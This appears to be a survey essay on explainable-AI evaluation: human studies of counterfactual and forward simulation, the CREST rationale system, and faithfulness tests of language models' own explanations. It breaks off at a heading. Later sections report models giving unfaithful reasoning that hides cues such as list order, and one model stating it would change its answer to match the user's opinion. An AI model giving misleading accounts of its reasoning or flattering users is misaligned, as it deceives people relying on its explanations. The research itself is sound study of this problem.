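A person can fail a counterfactual test because the explanation is poor, because they have forgotten it, or because the reasoning is hard. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) removed the first two causes by showing participants the complete rules of an imaginary system while they answered. The system recommended food or medicine to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables on a rainy day.

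Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In verification questions, they checked a given recommendation. In counterfactual questions, which are a changed-input test, they said whether changing one fact about the situation would change the alien's satisfaction with a given recommendation.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take a long break partway through. In all six experiments, counterfactual questions took longer than simulation questions, by an estimated 9 to 21 seconds. The odds of answering them correctly were 31% to 82% lower, and participants rated them 0.3 to 1.0 points harder on a five-point scale. In one experiment, the differences in time and accuracy were not significant after correction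 for the number of comparisons.

A likely reason for the lower accuracy on counterfactual questions is that they require applying the rules twice, once to the original situation and once to the changed one. Guessing can't explain it, because someone guessing at random would get half of the counterfactual questions right but very few of the simulation questions.

The same features of the rules slowed people down on all three kinds of question. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds and each extra line about one second, while repeating the same condition in several lines had no clear effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it occurred than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. So, at least for rules, making an explanation easier to use in one test probably makes it easier to use in the other. The study didn't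 compare rules with any other form of explanation.

### Editing without being able to predict

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that people make the change themselves. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested 173 crowd workers on both prediction and editing. The classifiers distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, so participants couldn't do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

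Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in a session of about 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the classifier's output and then had up to three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident in that output. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not alter what the review said about the stay. The classifier's confidence updated as they typed. Participants saw highlighted words only in the training reviews, and only after they had guessed.

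The table gives the results of editing on the test reviews, except that the column for correct guesses also covers the training reviews. The "linear student" is a simpler classifier that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's outputs.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Outputs flipped | Drop in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
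| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear student | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved participants' guesses, which stayed close to chance. But participants who had seen a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class flipped far more outputs than those without explanations, even though they could no longer see the list during the test. This was the only clear improvement in editing the test reviews. The paper's text also reports a significant benefit from seeing the linear classifier's own weights, but in its table of estimates the extra drop in confidence ranges from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes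 zero.

Arora and colleagues argue that editing can reveal partial knowledge. A participant can lower the classifier's confidence by knowing a few words that push its output one way, but guessing the output requires knowing how all the words in a review add up. This is a good reason to run both tests, since someone can score at chance on guessing and well above the control group on editing.

The editing scores can also reflect trial and error. Participants could see the confidence change after each edit even during the test, so someone who remembered a few promising words could try them one after another. People made 7.5 edits per review on average, so the average participant saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts. On a task this unfamiliar, seeing that many counterfactual examples was not enough to make people good at forward simulation. Those in the groups without explanations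 guessed only 53% to 57% of outputs correctly.

The study also shows that people follow highlights whether or not they are useful. With LIME, 67% of the first substitutions in a review fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, more than with any other method. Yet participants in the LIME group flipped slightly fewer outputs than the control group, in both training and the test.

### Changing one attribute without feedback

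Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran an editing test without live feedback. Their 340 online participants completed more than 27,000 trials, in which a small neural network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Each item had six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that participants couldn't use what they already knew about mushrooms.

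The explanations approximated the network's behaviour as a whole instead of explaining one prediction. The *Weights* group saw a number to multiply each attribute by, and the sign of the total gave the output. The *Rules* group saw a decision tree. The *Hybrid* group saw weights on some trials and rules on others. The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the items.

Participants first made 40 forward predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. In 40 counterfactual trials that followed, they tried to alter the network's output by changing one attribute as little as possible, and they were not told whether they had succeeded. The explanation was visible in half of the trials of each kind, and participants had to work from memory in the rest. The table gives the differences that Rawshan and colleagues found significant.

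| Task | Data | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Mushrooms | Rules visible / rules from memory | 78.7% / 63.9% |
| Forward | Wine | Rules visible / rules from memory | 74.8% / 63.9% |
| Forward | Mushrooms | Rules visible / weights visible | 78.7% / 65.6% |
| Forward | Wine | Weights from memory / rules from memory | 72.3% / 63.9% |
| Counterfactual | Wine | Weights / rules | 43.6% / 26.8% |

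People found rules harder to remember than weights, since hiding the rules lowered their scores by 11 to 15 points and hiding the weights made no significant difference. Everyone had already seen explanations on other trials, so these differences are not simulation gains. The study had no comparison group that saw no explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped overall.

Accuracy was much lower in the counterfactual task, which Rawshan and colleagues attribute to the need for inverse reasoning. To find out how people reason, they had asked 24 students to think aloud while doing both tasks, and identified seven strategies:

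- For forward prediction with weights, some students multiplied and added approximately, and others judged by eye whether the influential attributes were high or low. With rules, they followed the tree from the top.
- For counterfactual changes with weights, some worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by one attribute's weight, and others estimated the change by eye. With rules, they pushed an attribute past one of the tree's cut-offs. With either explanation, some repeated a change from an earlier trial.

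Rawshan and colleagues then built CoXAM, a computer model of these strategies with limits on memory and a penalty for time, and fitted it to each participant's answers. The fitted model implies that participants given rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual trials, although this was the least successful strategy. The strategy is quick, and participants got no feedback, so they couldn't find out that it wasn't working.

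The simulations suggest another cause, unrelated to people's reasoning. When simulated participants pushed a wine's attribute past a cut-off in the visible tree, the edit changed the tree's output in 61% of cases but the network's output in only 33%. With weights and changes estimated by eye, the figures were 56% and 50%. So although the tree agreed with the network on 90% of the unedited items, it did not reliably show where the network's output changed. The instruction to make the smallest possible change probably made this worse, because an edit that stops just past the tree's cut-off may not reach the network's boundary.

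These percentages come from simulations, and CoXAM matched people less closely in the counterfactual task (a correlation of 0.72 with human accuracy across conditions) than in the forward task (0.91). But the percentages suggest that many participants who failed had correctly understood a wrong explanation. The raw scores in the two tasks also have different baselines, because only the forward task has a fixed success rate for guessing.

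### Seeing more than one explanation

Participants in the Hybrid group saw either weights or rules on each trial, so their results can't show whether seeing both together helps. Rawshan and colleagues report no significant advantage for this group in either task. According to CoXAM, the group mostly relied on the tree, even for wine, where judging the weighted attributes by eye was slightly more accurate but took about two seconds longer.

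Participants in the Composite condition saw several explanations at once, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly in either test. On census records they gained only 0.3 points, although the Composite included LIME, which raised accuracy by 11.3 points when people saw it alone. The difference of about 11 points is within the margin of error of 13.6, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that four explanations for each of 16 examples are a lot to read and remember.

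The hotel study has the most encouraging result for a combination. Adding the list of 40 words to the highlights from the linear student raised the share of flipped outputs from 21% to 32%. Both parts gave the same kind of information, the highlights for one review and the list for the classifier as a whole, and neither was a counterfactual example. The combination did not improve forward prediction, where accuracy was 60.5% with the highlights alone and 55.7% with both.

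### Explanations that people like or rely on

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest ratings on both datasets, 4.78 for film reviews and 5.36 for census records. Composite was second on census records with 5.10. Prototype had the lowest rating on census records, 4.20, although it was the only explanation with a significant gain in the counterfactual test.

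Hase and Bansal also checked whether people who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the output on the altered input. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for census records. A modest relationship is still possible, as they acknowledge, but the ratings cannot replace the test.

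*Features of Explainability* (2022) found a similar mismatch for causal explanations, which state which feature led to a decision. Causal explanations helped people predict a simple system's decisions slightly more accurately than bare descriptions of the decisions did, but people were less satisfied with them. Counterfactual explanations did better on both measures. Among the 127 participants in the accuracy part of the study, they led to more accurate predictions than descriptions did, and slightly more accurate ones than causal explanations did.

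Studies of decision-making ask people to judge the case itself instead of predicting the model's output. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people to predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They saw either no explanation or one of four kinds: how much each feature mattered overall, how much each feature contributed to this prediction, similar cases, or a counterfactual example.

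Wang and Yin measured whether the explanations improved people's understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty, and their ability to trust it only when it was right. The effects differed considerably between the two tasks, one about reoffending and the other about forests. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about reoffending. An extended version with three experiments, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that many explanations achieved none of these aims when people knew little about the subject. When people knew more, feature contributions achieved more of the aims than the other kinds of explanation did.

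This result favours feature contributions over counterfactual examples for decision support, but it doesn't show which better helps people predict a model, because someone deciding about a defendant is trying to judge the defendant correctly rather than predict the model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of task directly and found that results on simplified proxy tasks did not predict results on actual decisions.

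### Matching an explanation to a test

In *Features of Explainability*, counterfactual examples helped people predict decisions, which suggests that they are useful for more than counterfactual simulation. Lists of important words helped people edit hotel reviews but did not improve their guesses, which suggests that the lists are useful for more than forward simulation. Each kind of explanation may still help with both tests but help more with one. These studies are too imprecise or too different from each other to test that.

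The data seem to matter at least as much as the test. On wine, people did better with weights than with rules in the counterfactual task and, when they worked from memory, in the forward task too. On mushrooms, they did better with visible rules than with visible weights in the forward task, and the counterfactual task showed no significant difference. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the mushrooms' attributes, which relate less linearly to the output, a pattern a tree can capture better. Someone choosing an explanation would then need to know how the model behaves before knowing which test the explanation suits.

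Small changes in procedure can also reverse a ranking. Anchor's developers reported that its rules gave people better precision in forward prediction than LIME's weights did, but LIME did better in Hase and Bansal's study. The earlier test let people skip items, which favours narrow rules like Anchor's. The size of an explanation also matters. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on property prices in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

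The studies are even harder to compare because they use "explanation" to mean different things, including one altered review, the weights for a whole network and a complete set of rules. Some participants could see the explanation during the test, while others had to remember it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) notes that nobody had formally linked the properties of explanations to tasks such as forward and counterfactual simulation, and tries to do so using programs trained to stand in for people.

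An experiment with people would need to give some participants selective rationales and others counterfactual examples for the same predictions of one classifier. The explanations would have to be visible in both tests or hidden in both. The experiment would also need many more participants than Hase and Bansal's. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so reducing it from 10 points to 2.5 would take about 16 times as many people, or more than 60 sessions for each combination of dataset and explanation instead of four.

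## CREST: training rationales and counterfactuals together

CREST uses selective rationales to generate counterfactual examples, then uses those examples to train better rationales. Treviso and colleagues built it in 2023 to combine the strengths of both. A rationale is part of how a classifier reaches its output, while a counterfactual example adds information from outside the model that is closer to how people reason about causes. They wrote that CREST "unifies" forward and counterfactual simulation. Its generator produces good edits, but the evidence that training on them improves rationales is weaker, and the experiments don't fully support the claim about simulation.

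### The same idea a year earlier

*Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) had already used counterfactuals to improve rationales before CREST, although Treviso and colleagues wrote that earlier work had not explored how to integrate the two methods.

They wanted to stop selectors from picking words that merely correlate with the label. Take the review "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific", labeled positive for smell. A selector may pick either phrase. Suppose it correctly picks "smells great". A language model rewrites this as "smells awful", and the label becomes negative. The training data now contain "tastes terrific" once with each label, so picking that phrase no longer helps a selector trained on both reviews predict the smell rating.

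If the first selector wrongly picks "tastes terrific", the method backfires because the rewritten review is negative about the taste and still positive about the smell, but its smell label is now negative. According to Plyler and colleagues, when the two phrases are equally informative, the method helps only if the first selector is wrong less than half the time.

On beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings, the share of selected words that people had also marked rose from 56% to 68% for appearance and from 45% to 62% for smell. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 17 points. When the program rewrote the rationales but kept the labels, as a control, the share fell to about 41% for both ratings, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

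### Generating the edits

CREST's generator has a masker and an editor. The masker, a SPECTRA model, selects the words to hide. The editor, T5, fills the gaps to suit the opposite label, as in MiCE.

CREST masks the whole rationale, whereas MiCE uses gradient scores to choose which words to mask and searches for the smallest mask that works. The table compares the two programs with fixed masks. A separate classifier evaluated the validity of the edits.

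| Edits | IMDB validity | IMDB edit size | IMDB perplexity | SNLI validity | SNLI edit size | SNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE, 30% mask | 77% | 0.39 | 79 | 77% | 0.40 | 60 |
| CREST, 30% mask | 76% | 0.33 | 67 | 75% | 0.29 | 62 |
| MiCE, 50% mask | 83% | 0.65 | 90 | 84% | 0.52 | 68 |
| CREST, 50% mask | 93% | 0.66 | 51 | 81% | 0.41 | 63 |
| Written by people | 93% | 0.14 | 73 | 94% | 0.42 | 65 |

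On IMDB with 30% masks, CREST and MiCE have about the same validity, but CREST's edits are smaller and have lower perplexity. With 50% masks, their edits are the same size and CREST's validity is ten points higher. On SNLI, MiCE has higher validity at both settings but makes larger edits. Comparing CREST at 50% with MiCE at 30% is fairer there because their edits are similar in size, and CREST then has higher validity, 81% to 77%. Treviso and colleagues write that CREST wins this comparison "across the board", but MiCE has lower perplexity.

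Some of the generated text is strange, which the averages don't show. For example, one reviewer praised Matthau's Einstein and a scene in which physicists play badminton. CREST's negative version of the review includes "I watched the zombies and thought they waited for Robbins to retrieve the junkie".

In a small human study, two PhD students rated edits of 50 IMDB reviews from 1 to 5, and two others did the same for 50 SNLI pairs, without knowing where each edit came from. On IMDB, CREST scored 4.1 for validity and 3.4 for naturalness, MiCE scored 2.8 and 2.3, and human edits scored 4.6 and 4.4. On SNLI, CREST and the human edits both scored 4.9 on both measures, and MiCE scored 4.4 and 4.7. Both programs used 50% masks, the setting at which MiCE's perplexity is highest. The study didn't test MiCE with its usual search for small edits, so it shows only that CREST is better at filling large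 gaps.

MiCE is also better for explaining a particular classifier, because its search checks every edit against that classifier. CREST can afterwards discard edits that its own predictor labels wrongly. With 30% masks, this raised validity from 76% to 86% on IMDB and from 75% to 96% on SNLI.

### Training on pairs

For the second half of the system, CREST generates an edited version of each training text and trains a new SPECTRA model on the pairs. The same networks process both texts. In the *factual flow*, the model selects a rationale $z$ from the original and predicts $\hat y$. In the *counterfactual flow*, it selects a rationale $\tilde z$ from the edited text and predicts $\tilde y$. Training minimises

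$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f(y_f, \hat y) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_c(y_c, \tilde y) + \lambda\big(\|z - z^*\|^2 + \|\tilde z - \tilde z^*\|^2\big)$$

The first two terms are the prediction errors on the original label $y_f$ and the opposite label $y_c$. The part in brackets is the agreement term, which compares $z$ with $z^*$, the words that the masker hid, and $\tilde z$ with $\tilde z^*$, the words that the editor inserted or substituted. Despite its name, the term doesn't compare the two rationales with each other, but they end up in the same places because their targets do.

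The IMDB review that calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash" shows how this works. CREST's positive version loses six words of the original: "terrible", "It is pure trash" and the second "this". It gains seven: "movie", "worth seeing", "It's very funny" and "it". Suppose the masker hid exactly those six words, and that partway through training the new model makes these selections:

- From the original, it selects "terrible", "pure", "trash" and "screwed". It has missed three target words and added one, so the squared distance is 4.
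- From the edited version, it selects "worth", "seeing", "very", "funny" and "screwed". Again it has missed three and added one, which gives another 4.

If the predictor gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the prediction errors are 0.105 and 0.223. With the weights that Treviso and colleagues used for IMDB, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the loss is

$$0.105 + 0.01 \times 0.223 + 0.001 \times 8 \approx 0.12$$

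The ordinary prediction error makes up most of this, and the two new terms only nudge the model.

They make the model rely a little less on "screwed", which the editor did not change. The reviewer's closing remark about being "still screwed up" now appears in one negative and one positive review, so it predicts neither label. This helps if the remark was incidental. But if it was a real complaint that the masker missed, the model learns to ignore valid evidence, as in the failure that Plyler and colleagues analysed.

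### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Treviso and colleagues tested the trained models on ordinary test sets, contrast sets (examples that people had edited slightly to change the label), and reviews from other sources. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. "Edits added" means the model trained on CREST's edits as ordinary extra examples, without the agreement term.

| Test data | Originals only | Edits added | Agreement term |
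|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.1 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Revised IMDB | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Contrast IMDB | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Four other review sets, average | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| SNLI | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Hard SNLI | 73.7 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| Revised SNLI | 71.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |

On sentiment, the agreement term gave the best average on every set in the table, but it beat training on the originals by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy on single datasets varied between runs by up to 2.4 points (one standard deviation). A simpler method, adding filtered edits equal to 4% of the training data, did just as well on the four other review sets, with an average of 83.8.

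The fall on revised SNLI, from 71.1 to 67.0, is much larger than the variation between runs. It is also unexpected, because this test set consists of small label-changing edits, which training on counterfactuals should help with. The same counterfactuals did no harm when used as ordinary extra training examples, so the agreement training is the likely cause. Its weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for SNLI, a hundred times the value for IMDB, which may have tied the model too closely to the masker's choices. Treviso and colleagues don't discuss the fall, and write that the two ways of using the counterfactuals "interchangeably yield top results across datasets".

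### What raised the flip rate

The interpretability results for sentiment are the main evidence that CREST improves rationales. Plausibility is the probability that a word people highlighted scores higher than one they didn't, so 0.5 is chance. The forward score is the communication success rate with a linear student. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Training | Plausibility | Forward score | Flip rate |
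|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.673 ± 0.02 | 91.7 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 2.8 |
| Human edits added | 0.672 ± 0.04 | 91.4 ± 1.5 | 80.5 ± 4.2 |
| CREST edits added | 0.676 ± 0.01 | 91.7 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.1 |
| CREST edits with agreement term | 0.690 ± 0.02 | 91.9 ± 0.8 | 86.4 ± 1.6 |

The forward score barely moved. Treviso and colleagues say that the last model beats the others on plausibility "by a large margin", but the gain of 0.017 is smaller than the standard deviation, so it could be due to chance. On inference, every change was small. Plausibility rose from 0.774 to 0.781, the forward score stayed at 59.3, and the flip rate rose from 70.0 to 70.7.

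The rise of about five points in the sentiment flip rate is less likely to be noise, but it may not come from better rationales. The flip rate counts how often the classifier's label changes after an edit. A classifier trained on thousands of CREST's edits, each with its intended label, has learned to give such edits that label, which would raise the flip rate even if the rationales were no better.

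The results in the table fit this explanation. The flip rate rose in both models trained on CREST's edits but not in the one trained on human edits, although the human edits were far fewer, equal to 8% of the training data. Adding CREST's edits alone produced about 3.4 of the 5.3 points. The agreement term may have contributed the rest by training the model to select the words that the masker would hide, which leaves the editor with the kind of gaps it was trained to fill.

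Differences in rationale length could also affect the flip rate. All the models had the same budget, but the paper doesn't report how many words each one selected. A fairer comparison would match the lengths and use an editor that wasn't used in training.

Neither simulation score involved people, and the counterfactual score doesn't measure simulation, because nobody predicted an output on a changed input. The forward score didn't clearly improve, so the two scores give only weak support to the claim to unify the two tests.

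### Looking for the other side in the same text

Counterfactual evidence can also come from unedited text. CAR, the system introduced in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), selects a separate rationale for each label, like a list of pros and cons. In one beer review with a positive rating for appearance, it picked "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" for the positive label and "really light body like water" for the negative one. The second phrase is a complaint about how the beer feels in the mouth, not its appearance.

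For the positive label, CAR trains one selector to pick words from positive reviews and another to pick words from negative reviews. A third network receives only the selected words and predicts which selector picked them. The first selector is trained to help the third network predict correctly, and the second is trained to make it predict incorrectly.

Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The rival selector picks words from negative reviews, so "excellent" can appear in at most 5% of its selections. The first selector can therefore distinguish its selections from the rival's by picking "excellent". Picking commas wouldn't help, because nearly every review contains one and the rival could pick them too. This competition discourages the first selector from using punctuation to signal the label to the predictor, which can happen when a selector and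 a predictor only cooperate.

Chang and colleagues tested CAR on Amazon book and electronics reviews that set out pros and cons. About 70% of the words it selected for the true label were in the matching part of the review, compared with 50% to 55% for the standard 2016 design. For the opposite label, the figure was 72% to 76%. They also showed people only the opposite-label rationales and counted a wrong guess about the review's sentiment as a success. This tests whether the words argue for the other label, but not whether a reader could tell which edit would change the classifier's output.

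### Deleting words from the rationale

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, put a counterfactual question into the training of the selector itself. Their method, causal rationalization, removes one selected word at a time and runs the predictor again. Each word gets the score

$$\max\big(0,\; P(y \mid \text{rationale}) - P(y \mid \text{rationale without the word})\big)$$

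where $y$ is the label. Under assumptions that they state, this is a lower bound on the probability that the word is both necessary and sufficient for the label. Training rewards selections whose words score highly. To save computation, it checks only a random sample of the selected words each time.

On beer reviews, adding the causal part to the model raised its match with people's highlights (F1) from 30 to 39 for aroma. The match rose by 3 points for palate and 1 point for appearance. Zhang and colleagues also planted punctuation that agreed with the label 80% of the time. Without the causal part, the model selected 98% of this punctuation in the aroma reviews and 23% in the palate reviews. With the causal part, it selected 38% and 3%.

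The three-word classifier outputs "positive" if a review contains "moving" or contains both "great" and "acting". Applying it to a review with all three words shows what kind of necessity this is.

| Selected words | Score of each word |
|---|---|
| "moving" | 1 |
| "great", "acting" | 1, 1 |
| "great", "moving" | 0, 1 |
| "great", "acting", "moving" | 0, 0, 0 |

Every word scores 1 in the two sufficient sets and in no other selection. "Moving" scores 1 because the rationale is empty without it, but deleting "moving" from the review would leave the output positive. Deleting the contrastive set "great", "moving" would flip the output, yet one of its words scores 0. So the method makes rationales less redundant, but it doesn't make them show which edit to the review would change the output. Zhang and colleagues find that the average score falls as the rationale gets longer, which is expected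 when texts repeat their evidence, and they advise comparing only rationales of equal length.

### From trained maskers to prompts

CREST's masker and editor were both built on T5-small, but its successors mostly prompt large language models instead. FIZLE, from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), prompts a language model to identify the important words and then write the edit. Identifying the words first kept the edited text closer in meaning to the original than asking for the edit directly, but flipped fewer labels. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) lists CREST alongside FIZLE and ZeroCF, which takes the important words from a feature attribution method.

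Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, followed CREST's order of work even more closely. They prompted language models to identify the rationale for their own answer and then to edit only those words so that the answer would change to a given target. The edits often failed to produce the target, and on school mathematics problems most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. A prompted model's rationale consists of words it labels as important, whereas CREST's predictor receives only the words in the rationale.

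Work on selective rationales has continued separately. Like CAR's rival selector, the attacker that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025 searches an unedited text for words that support the wrong label.

### Rewarding the simulation itself

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a simulator's predictions as the training signal, which CREST did not do. The explained model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The simulator, also a language model, reads the question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the explained model's answer to a changed question. Training reinforces reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the explained model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly.

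In one set of experiments, the original question contained a planted cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the changed question left it out. Before training, gpt-oss-120b rarely wrote that it was following such cues. On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, the simulator detected 87% of these cases, with false alarms in under 3% of the others. In one example, the trained model argued that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion.

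Accuracy on SNLI rose by only about two points for changed questions that a language model had written more freely. On two of the four datasets in this part of the study, a simulator that was not shown the reasoning also improved, so the explained model's answers had become easier to predict. Training can thus raise a simulation score by changing the model without improving the explanation, and CREST's flip rate has the same weakness. Hase and Potts trained separately for the two kinds of change and saw no transfer between them.

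*VeriSpoof* (2026) edits the rationale instead of the input. Its model takes a recording, states which parts of the speech are synthetic, if any, and then decides whether the recording is genuine. In 20% of the training examples with rationales, the researchers reverse that statement and train the model only on the decision that follows. The aim is to make the decision depend on the statement, which selective rationales achieve by design.

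*Would this change your answer?* trained language models to take the changed-input test on themselves. Each model saw a record of its own behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to say whether the edit would change that behaviour. The models improved considerably, including on prompts from a new source and on planted cues that the training had not covered. But a different model trained on the same records did equally well, so there was no sign that the models were using private knowledge of their own workings. Training the same models to write explanations instead gave the mixed results described earlier.

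## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Someone asked the language model Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and justified the choice in its written reasoning by saying that the show "was a big hit". But the show was also first on the list. *Would this change your answer?* reports that when an investigating program moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader who trusted the reasoning would have expected the model to pick the show wherever it appeared on the list.

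Selective rationales and most machine-made counterfactual examples have some connection to the model they explain. A selective rationale is the only text that the predictor receives, and a program such as MiCE runs the classifier on its edits to see which ones change its prediction. A free-text rationale has no such connection, because a language model writes it as it writes any other text, and it learned to write from text in which people give sensible reasons for what they do. Even when the model writes its reasoning before the answer, the two may be unconnected, because the model still processes the whole question and can arrive at the answer without using the reasoning.

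Forward simulation on the same input is a poor check on these explanations because most of them reveal the answer. Researchers therefore change the input and test whether the explanation helps a simulator predict the model's new answer.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues were the first to run this test on free-text explanations, in 2023. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

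Besides precision, the share of correct predictions on the questions that an explanation settles, they measure *generality*, which is how varied those questions are.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader then uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to the same question about sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats. The reader infers "yes" for the three birds but can't infer an answer for bats. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins and ostriches, the precision is 1/3, because only one of the three predictions matches the model's answer. Both "no" answers are correct, but they contradict the explanation.

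Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. One similarity measure ignores very common words and divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word out of three, as do the other two pairs, so the generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An explanation that humans don't eat meat would apply to more varied questions than one that Muslims don't eat pork.

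On the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, with people as simulators, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than a justification written afterwards. As a control, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score depends on the explanation's content. But they did not measure a baseline without explanations, so it is unknown how much of the roughly 80% precision readers would have reached from the original question and answer alone.

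People also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging by factual correctness and logical coherence. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), although raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. The precision scores are also noisy because each rests on few questions, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result suggests that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

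In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with human simulators on StrategyQA about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Later studies have mostly used language models as simulators, which makes much larger tests practical.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues ran such a test in 2026 and included the missing baseline. Their 18 explained models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model chose between two answers about a described case, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave, and explained its choice. Each of seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. Five language models acted as simulators, which saw the explained model's answer to the first case in a pair and predicted its answer to the second, with and without the explanation.

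Explanations raised the simulators' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, which is the share of the simulators' original errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37%. It varied even more between tasks, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no measurable gain. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

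The share of explanations that misled all five simulators ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. On the income data, these misleading explanations were more common when the second case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used relevant features, and were not hiding a social bias they had learned not to admit.

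No explanation could have removed all the errors, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. A simulator that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% reached with the model's explanations.

A sensible explanation might help a simulator no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over three models in each family.

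| Family of the explained model | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models answered without hidden reasoning, so the advantage can't come only from access to such reasoning.

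I read the table mostly the other way.

Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained when a model from another family wrote the explanation, so most of what helped the simulators was not specific to the explained model. The models that wrote the substitute explanations were also explaining their own answers. An outside observer who had studied the explained model's behaviour might have done better.

### Unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations

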